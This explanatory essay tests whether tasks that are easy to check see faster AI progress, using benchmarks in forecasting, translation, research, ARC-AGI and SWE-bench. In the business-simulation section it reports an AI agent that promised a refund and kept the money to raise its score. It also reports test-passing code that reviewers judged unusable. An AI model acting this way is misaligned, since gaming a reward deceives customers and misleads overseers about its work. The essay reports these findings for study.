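Written rubrics, which break a judgement into smaller ones, are another substitute. A doctor might list ten things that a good reply to a patient should contain, and a language model can then check for each one. The expert only has to do this work once, as with an answer key. But an answer can satisfy every item on a list and still be bad. Artificial Analysis describes a legal benchmark whose designers now give no credit to work that contains a significant invented fact, even if it meets every criterion.

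A language model can also judge an answer as a whole, but this is unreliable for fiction. *POLARIS* (2026) tested two model judges on pairs of stories that they had scored within 15 points of each other. When the researchers swapped the order of the stories, the judges kept the same verdict only 31–58% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so the lowest figures suggest that the judge often chose a story because of its position. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a model judge's scores for 15 long stories correlated at 0.55 with human ratings and were 5.7 points higher on average. Human readers also differed by 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, so no judge could match all of them.

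Better training data can improve an AI judge. In *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026), a judge trained on experts' preferences favoured a new story-writing system over an ordinary model in 72 of 100 cases. Three professional writers favoured it in 73.3% of their judgements on 30 pairs. *StoryAlign* (2026) built about 6,000 training pairs from stories that readers had voted on. It found that simply contrasting human stories with AI ones worked poorly, probably because the judge could learn to recognise AI writing without learning what makes a story good.

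### Translation in common and rare languages

Translation is a useful test of the data explanation because a program can score it equally easily in any language, while the amount of text to learn from varies enormously between languages. The program compares short runs of letters and words in the output with a professional translation and gives a score from 0 to 100. This check is crude because a good translation may use different words.

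Translation into English gives the cleanest comparison. For a benchmark called FLORES-200, Meta had professionals translate 3,001 English sentences into about 200 languages. When a system translates them back into English, the same program scores its output against the same original sentences, whichever language it starts from. In 2022, Meta's own system, NLLB-200, averaged 63.5 when it started from languages with plenty of translated text. It averaged 54.4 from languages with fewer than a million publicly available sentence pairs, and the check can't explain that gap because it was the same for both groups.

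General language models initially struggled more with rare languages than conventional translation systems did. In 2023 Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 204 languages and found that it did worse than conventional systems in 84.1% of them. The amount of text available in a language was the best predictor of how well ChatGPT compared. Languages with little text online also often differ greatly from English in grammar and attract less investment, which may add to the problem.

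More recent scores come from a related test, in which models answer the same multiple-choice exam in different languages. The answer key stays the same, so no one has to score a translation.

| Language of the exam | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84% | 91% |
| Bengali | 73% | 89% |
| Swahili | 79% | 88% |
| Yoruba | not reported | 81% |

The gap between Spanish and Bengali shrank from 11 points to two. Part of that may be due to better translations of the test, since OpenAI used machine translations in 2023 and professional ones in 2025. Yoruba still lagged by ten points. It has tens of millions of speakers but relatively little online text for models to learn from.

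A small amount of data can greatly improve machine translation of a language with almost no text. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English, compared with 51.6 for a person who had learned from the same materials. In February 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of the book's benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

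## Strategy and scientific research

Readers can judge a short story in minutes but have to wait for the votes to judge a forecast of next year's election. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish this delay from a deeper problem, the lack of any standard for judging a new concept. Biologists usually know what would confirm a hypothesis, even if the experiments take months. But no existing standard could have measured the value of entropy or the gene when the concept was new, because its value came from later work that it made possible. Cao and Yang also argue that AI has made discoveries fastest where checks are easy and automatic. Slow feedback affects forecasting, business and research in different ways, so comparing them is a good way to test how much delay matters.

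### Forecasts of world events

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A single question is a poor test of forecasting skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 57%. The first forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.017 lower on average, but the second will score better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It takes about 200 separate questions like this to distinguish the difference from chance.

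A gap of that size has also mattered in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best language models 0.017 points behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Models had improved by 0.015 points in the year to October 2025. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. A program generates the dataset questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, while the market questions come from sites where people bet on or predict events. If the trend continued, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August.

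AI reached both points slightly early. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The overall accuracy of this system, and of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters.

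"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". If the DeepMind system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a result at least this unfavourable to it would turn up about 14% of the time, which is too often to rule out equality. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI still trailed top professional forecasters and would catch up in about six months.

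Another complication with market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants did worse than they would have by copying that price. After adjusting for the number of entrants, none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A draw between them on these questions may therefore mean mainly that both stayed close to the market price.

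### Training on questions that are already settled

Developers can avoid much of the wait for answers when training a model to predict events, because past events have already settled a huge number of questions. A developer can take a model whose training text ends in January, ask it questions that were settled between February and June, and let it search only articles published before each outcome. A program then rewards the model according to what happened. Even if a question took two months to settle, the program can check the prediction immediately because the outcome is already recorded. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way, and it predicted events about as accurately as OpenAI's o1.

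The danger is leakage, in which the model gets information from after the forecast date. An old web page may contain a later update, or the outcome may appear in the model's training text. The model then learns to look for hints instead of weighing evidence, and its test scores overstate its forecasting ability. If a system that normally scores 0.12 had the answers to 5% of the questions, its average would drop to 0.114, enough to close about a third of a 0.017-point gap.

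*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a test on two sets of past questions in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster scored 0.111. About 1.65% of the system's search results leaked information, but the share of affected questions may have been larger because the system can run many searches for one question. The developers also tested it on 64 open questions, where leakage is impossible, but the sample was too small to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

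AI's progress in forecasting is therefore evidence against the idea that a check has to be fast, but not against Wei's version of the verifier's law, which allows for answer keys.

### Business decisions

Past business decisions are much harder to reuse than past forecasting questions, because a decision changes the outcome used to judge it and a forecast rarely does. A program can score a new forecast of an old election against the result, but a company that raised its prices in 2019 has no record of what would have happened if it had cut them.

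A simulated company avoids this problem. In Vending-Bench, a test by the startup Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while a program simulates the customers. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, so judging it by that run alone would have been misleading.

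By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a year-long version with an average of about $8,000. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. The score is the final bank balance, so not paying the refund raised the score.

Real customers were harder to deal with. In spring 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The shop did better later in the year with newer models, better tools and different procedures, but it is hard to say which of these helped.

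One success or failure is weak evidence of a strategy's quality because luck and other people's decisions also affect the result. Suppose a good strategy works 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. If an observer initially thinks a strategy is equally likely to be good or poor, seeing it work once should raise the chance that it is good to only 60%. Telling which it is correctly 95% of the time would take about 65 independent attempts. A company that makes one such decision a year would need 65 years, and its market would change in that time.

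Researchers can instead test advice on many companies at once. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly chose some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive an AI adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp. On average, the advice had no clear effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

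This trial tested an old model, and the result depended on which advice the owners chose to follow. The trial also took months to produce one comparison, whereas DeepSeek's training program could mark a mathematics answer almost instantly. Nobody could train a model on business outcomes at that rate. It is therefore mostly unknown whether current AI is good or bad at strategy.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

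Experiments on AI models run in software, so researchers can repeat them and score the results quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose such experiments and interpret the results. The test has eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and modelling human preferences. Each attempt works as follows:

1. The model or person under test describes an experiment in words.
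2. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result.
3. The model or person decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.
4. A program scores the final solution on data that the model or person hasn't seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

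Models' efficiency in reaching good solutions had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final solutions had doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

The models seldom did anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 of the models' final solutions. They found none in the experts' solutions either, so the tasks may not reward invention. The models were more clearly weak at accounting for chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

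TasteVal's tasks are designed to be easy to check, and scoring typically takes under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the model couldn't see its scores or learn how the scoring worked. Comparing the two versions is close to a natural experiment on the effect of checking, because the underlying tasks stayed the same.

| Model | Efficiency relative to experts, with scores | Without scores |
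|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Without the scores, the models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, which is only three or four months of progress at a doubling time of three months. The drop was proportionally similar for both models, so the results give no reason to think that progress is slower without the scores. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the last column understates how well the models compare with people.

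The models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of the training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden test. How easily a task can be checked therefore depends partly on the ability of the system trying to solve it, a factor the verifier's law leaves out.

### Faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

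Evidence from inside an AI company also points to acceleration. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. As a rough guess, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research.

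These figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. They can't show whether AI is also improving faster at work that is hard to judge. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks.

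Pretraining loss is a much more exact measure. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next in a text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

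Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's value to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

Loss has all five of Wei's properties, but it was just as easy to measure in 2022, so ease of checking can't explain the acceleration. Each attempt to lower loss also requires training a model, which can take far longer than measuring the result.

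Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve and notes that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come after pretraining, when the company trained its models to reason. This fits the verifier's law, because that training relied heavily on answers that a program could check. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, a concern that the curve's sudden bend is an artefact of measuring loss on a small sample of text.

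### Choosing questions

Researchers have to decide what is worth studying before they can design an experiment. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a summary of a published paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They separately judged how convincingly each study would answer its question and how much people would learn from the answer.

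GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly all the leading models from 2026 won on design, but most still lost on the value of the question. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were valuable. This task lacks Wei's first property, a shared idea of what a good answer is, so faster grading wouldn't help much. It is also unclear whether AI is poor at choosing questions or the graders' preferences are largely personal. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so even the result on design depends on how convincing the proposals looked.

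Experts sometimes agree on which research proposal is better. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred choice about 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged models' research proposals by later events instead of opinions. It gave six models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. As with forecasting, nobody has to wait a year for the answers once they are in an archive. But this check rewards predicting what researchers will do, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

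### Discoveries that still need an experiment

Searching biological data can take only hours, but understanding the results takes much longer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

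Its originality is also in dispute. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied, but didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic has said that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Laboratory work could establish what the enzymes do, but not how much of the discovery was Claude's.

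An older example shows how long confirmation can take. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug, and had a candidate by early 2021 after about 18 months. In 2025, a journal published results from a trial with 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average and those on a placebo lost some, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works. Even if the drug had been designed in a day, these results would still have taken another four years.

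Scientists report a similar imbalance. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The figures are scientists' own impressions, and a growing backlog could also mean that AI produces many ideas that aren't worth testing.

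### What slow checking holds back

Slow checking most clearly limits the rate of confirmed results. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a whole economy in which the cost of doing work with AI falls faster than the cost of verifying it, so people's capacity to check the work becomes the limit. The argument is theoretical, but the survey and the drug trial fit it.

Choosing better ideas to test can raise this limit. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one turns out to be right. If AI supplies 50 ideas instead of ten, the laboratory only gains a backlog. But if AI picks the ten to test well enough that two are right, confirmed results double without faster testing. TasteVal suggests that models are getting better at this kind of choice in AI research, where they can practise on quick experiments. It is not yet clear whether the skill transfers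 to biology.

When answers are hard to check, it is also harder to tell how capable AI is. Kinniment and colleagues find that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. AI could get much better at business strategy or choosing research questions without anyone noticing for years.

The evidence that slow checking holds back ability itself is weaker. AI matched or nearly matched superforecasters on questions that take weeks or months to settle, and hiding the scores in TasteVal set the models back by only a few months of progress. But in both cases the models could draw on many earlier answers, from settled questions or from practice on other tasks with quick checks. Without such answers, slow checking may hold back ability, because each completed laboratory experiment also provides a label for training the next model.

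## Benchmarks and researcher attention

Wei's evidence for the verifier's law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved them. But these benchmarks are a selected sample, a problem that METR and Narayanan also raised. Wei writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four of the five properties, and that a benchmark without them "would struggle to become popular". The sample therefore has too few hard-to-check benchmarks to show whether AI improves more slowly on them.

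### The shared-benchmark method

Researchers have organised their work around easy checks since the 1980s, using a method with four parts:

1. An organiser publishes examples with correct answers, and everyone can train on them.
2. The organiser keeps a second set of examples hidden.
3. A program scores every entry on the hidden set.
4. The organiser publishes a ranking.

The method grew out of a funding crisis. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared speech-recognition researchers to mad inventors, and an earlier report by a committee that Pierce chaired had already led the American government to cut its spending on machine translation. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a new speech programme in which every group had to take the same tests. The usual score was the word error rate:

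(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and a speech recognition program writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has made two errors, one wrong word and one extra word, for six spoken words, an error rate of 33%. The linguist Mark Liberman, who worked in the field at the time, credits these tests with making the funding possible, because officials could see whether their money was producing results. In this case, the easy check came first and attracted the attention. Progress still took decades, and Microsoft's system didn't match professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations until 2016, when its error rate was 5.9%.

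ImageNet made the method famous. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues paid online workers to label millions of photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 programs competed each year to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reached 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. By 2017 the best rate was about 2.3%. The check was the same in all eight contests, so it can't explain the sudden improvement in 2012, but the ranking made that improvement obvious, and within two years nearly every entrant was using neural networks. CASP played a similar role in protein structure prediction, as did WeatherBench in weather forecasting.

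A benchmark that is easy to check may still get little attention. In 2022, Simon Ott and colleagues collected data on 3,765 benchmarks for images and language. AI systems quickly approached the maximum score on a large share of them, but many others never came into wide use. In 2021, Bernard Koch and colleagues found that research on most tasks was concentrating on fewer and fewer data sets, and that over half of all recorded uses involved data sets from twelve institutions. The neglected benchmarks would be the natural comparison group for testing the attention explanation, but they have few recorded scores, so the record doesn't show whether AI got better at those tasks anyway.

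### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2024

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best case for studying researcher attention, because their answers could be checked exactly for years before AI made much progress on them. François Chollet published them in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program then compares the answer with the correct grid cell by cell. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

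The solver can also use the examples to check its own work. A system that writes a short program for the rule can run it on the example pairs and discard the program if any output is wrong.

| Contest | Prize money | Teams | Puzzles | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% |
| 2024 | over $1 million | 1,430 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | $1 million | 1,455 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
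| 2026 | nearly $1 million | 8,466 in two contests | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no neural network in that contest scored above 1%. Two smaller contests followed, each with $100,000 in prizes, and by early 2024 the record was still only 33%. Chollet and colleagues attribute this to a lack of progress towards general intelligence, since AI systems in those years were mostly getting bigger and memorising more.

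Their own figures suggest that a lack of effort mattered too. Together, the 2020 entries could have solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, well above the record three years later. One entrant eventually reached 40% with the old search method.

In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest with over $1 million in prizes. Over its five months, a team called MindsAI raised its score from 33% to 55.5%, but gave up its claim to a prize by keeping its method secret. In 2023 the team had pioneered test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. The idea therefore predated the contest, but the prize gave many other teams a reason to copy and improve it.

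Models were improving at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5% of one set of puzzles when asked directly, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 18%. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of programs per puzzle and testing them on the examples. An easy way to check answers had been available since 2019, but his method also needed a model that could write useful programs and someone willing to combine the two, neither of which had been available that long.

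In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 data set. The Decoder reports that the released version of o3, which wasn't trained directly on the puzzles, scored 41% to 53%. That version was also smaller and used less computing power, so the gap can't be attributed only to the preview's training on the puzzles.

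### Better models or more effort

The 2025 contest switched to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), $700,000 of the prize money would go to teams that scored 85% using four modest graphics processors for 12 hours, without internet access. Nobody came close in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed that mark a year later. The prize had stayed about the same size, so money doesn't explain the change. The number of teams grew almost sixfold, but the models they could build on had also improved.

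Two results from the same public leaderboard show roughly how much researchers' effort and strong general models each contributed. A small model that its developers trained from scratch scored 35.69%, more than the 2025 winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% by adapting an open general-purpose model with 176 billion parameters, and credits many engineering choices rather than any single one. Effort alone seems to have helped, but much less than effort combined with a strong general model.

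Some of the small systems also suggest that the early stall wasn't inevitable. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Their program could have run on 2020 hardware, but they had six more years of other people's ideas to draw on, and Claude helped with their code and research.

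ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, allows a better separation, because ARC Prize tests every model with the same standard software.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the model, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 to Claude Fable 5.2 in December | ARC Prize's own set-up | below 1% to 81.2% |
| the software around the model | Claude Opus 5 | 30% to 100% |
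| the model's memory of its earlier reasoning | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% to 97.5% |

The spring scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the Opus 5 result from NVIDIA (2026), and the rest from Faisal. NVIDIA's engineers worked on the public games, so their 100% is less impressive than 100% on hidden games would be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 with no change to the model. Better models and more work on the surrounding software both produced very large gains within nine months, though the games were no easier to check.

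The first row probably doesn't measure general ability alone, because the companies also knew about the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a company could prepare a model for puzzles it has never seen. The model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover the likely test puzzles so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's private numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. This method works only for tasks with a reliable check, and a company will use it only if it cares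 about the score.

A large prize didn't bring immediate results either. ARC-AGI-3 had a $700,000 grand prize and plenty of publicity from its launch in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 stayed below 1%, and the prize was still unclaimed in December. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will require new ideas instead of new applications of known ones, and new ideas may be much harder to score.

### SWE-bench and the market for practice tasks

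In software, effort can gather around the part of a job that can be checked. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023. They started with about 90,000 changes that programmers had made to 12 popular Python projects. They kept only the 2,294, about one in forty, that fixed a reported problem and came with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. SWE-bench later became the benchmark that companies advertised most.

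Claude 2, the best model at first, solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI then paid programmers to pick out 500 sound tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, and by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of those. The second set is cleaner, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the rise is real. Researchers also used the same approach to create training tasks. In 2025 Yang and colleagues produced 50,000 from 128 projects, largely by breaking working code and keeping the cases where a test then failed.

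Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the parts of software work that automated tests don't check. In August 2025 METR had it attempt 18 real tasks from two software projects. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers considered none of the passing work they examined ready to use, because of gaps in documentation, testing or code quality. The sample is small and the model is old, but we would expect this pattern if developers had trained the model mainly to pass tests.

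A training environment is a practice task with its own software and automatic grader. Making these environments has become a business. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. Some are copies of well-known websites where an agent can practise booking a room or buying a book.

AI companies also pay for training on tasks that a program can't grade. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can reliably automate a task when pretraining covers the relevant knowledge and the task provides a verifiable signal. But building verifiers is expensive specialist work, so the paper expects the next tasks to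 be automated to be the ones society is willing to pay for.

### Tuning to the test

When developers put enough effort into raising a score, it can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Chatbot Arena, a popular benchmark, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It lacks Wei's first property, because voters needn't agree on what a good answer is. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

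Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of data from the site. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test when trained with none of this data, and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on a general-knowledge exam didn't improve. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But Meta's conduct supports the general point, since the Llama 4 version that ranked second was a special one, and the version people could download ranked 32nd.

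Companies can tune for exact checks too. The startup Poetiq raised GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to 75% by adjusting the prompt and surrounding code, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In 2015 the ImageNet organisers banned Baidu for a year because its team had used extra accounts to test its models on the hidden images about 200 times.

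Tuning explains less of ImageNet's progress than these stories might suggest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures using the original procedure and ran the old systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems' ranking hardly changed.

Forecasters usually attribute AI progress to more computing and better algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that even when nobody cheats, much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data, meaning data closer to what the benchmarks measure. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 may well be better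 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that.

Millidge offers this as an impression from experience and suggests a test, which is to train model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, using the same amount of computing each time. In 2024 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face ran half of that experiment. They kept a model's design and the amount of training fixed, but trained it on web pages selected for their educational value. The model's score rose from 33% to 37% on a broad exam and from 46% to 57% on school science questions.

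Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* extends the argument to the history of the field, describing each major breakthrough as opening up a new source of data: labelled pictures, web text, human ratings and finally verifiers.

### Whether attention is a rival explanation

A defender of the verifier's law can accept nearly all of this and reply that easy checking speeds progress partly by attracting researchers. DARPA funded speech recognition because it could measure the results, and companies buy training environments because a program can grade the tasks in them. If easy checking works this way, a study that compares only tasks with equal attention removes part of the effect it is meant to measure.

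Researchers' attention is also more productive when checks are cheap. At a fifth of a cent per program, the figure from the training of small coding models, $1 million pays for about 500 million attempts and their verdicts. If an expert comparison of two pieces of office work costs $100, the same money pays for 10,000. A model may learn more from one expert verdict than from one test result, but hardly 50,000 times more.

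The two explanations lead to different predictions. If attention is the main cause, similar spending should bring similar progress, however hard the answers are to check. If easy checking itself speeds progress, each dollar should achieve less on tasks that are hard to check. Companies rarely publish what they spend on a particular skill, so nobody can yet make that comparison properly.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether attention and funding can make up for answers that are hard to check. The Vesuvius Challenge offered prizes for reading carbonised Roman scrolls from X-ray scans, with specialists in ancient papyri as judges. Scholars had worked on the scrolls for decades, but within a year of the launch in March 2023, three students won $700,000 for recovering more than 2,000 characters. This suggests that attention can make up for difficult checking, although the students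 could train on scroll fragments where the ink was visible. In contrast, the MD Anderson cancer centre in Houston spent about $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments, and shelved it without ever using it on patients. However, Watson was 2010s technology and might have failed even with a perfect way to check its recommendations.

The opposite case is an easily checked task that nobody has tried to make models better at. Rare programming languages come close, since presumably few developers have trained a model specifically for Befunge-98. GPT-5.4 still solved almost every Befunge-98 problem once it could run its own code. This can't be due to attention to that language, though it may be due to the attention developers have given Python.

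A fairer test would use the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues found hardly anyone had adopted. Researchers could pick some that a program can score and others that need human judges, then run models from 2020 to 2026 on all of them. If AI improved much faster on the ones a program can score, attention to those particular benchmarks couldn't be the reason, because hardly anyone was competing on either kind.
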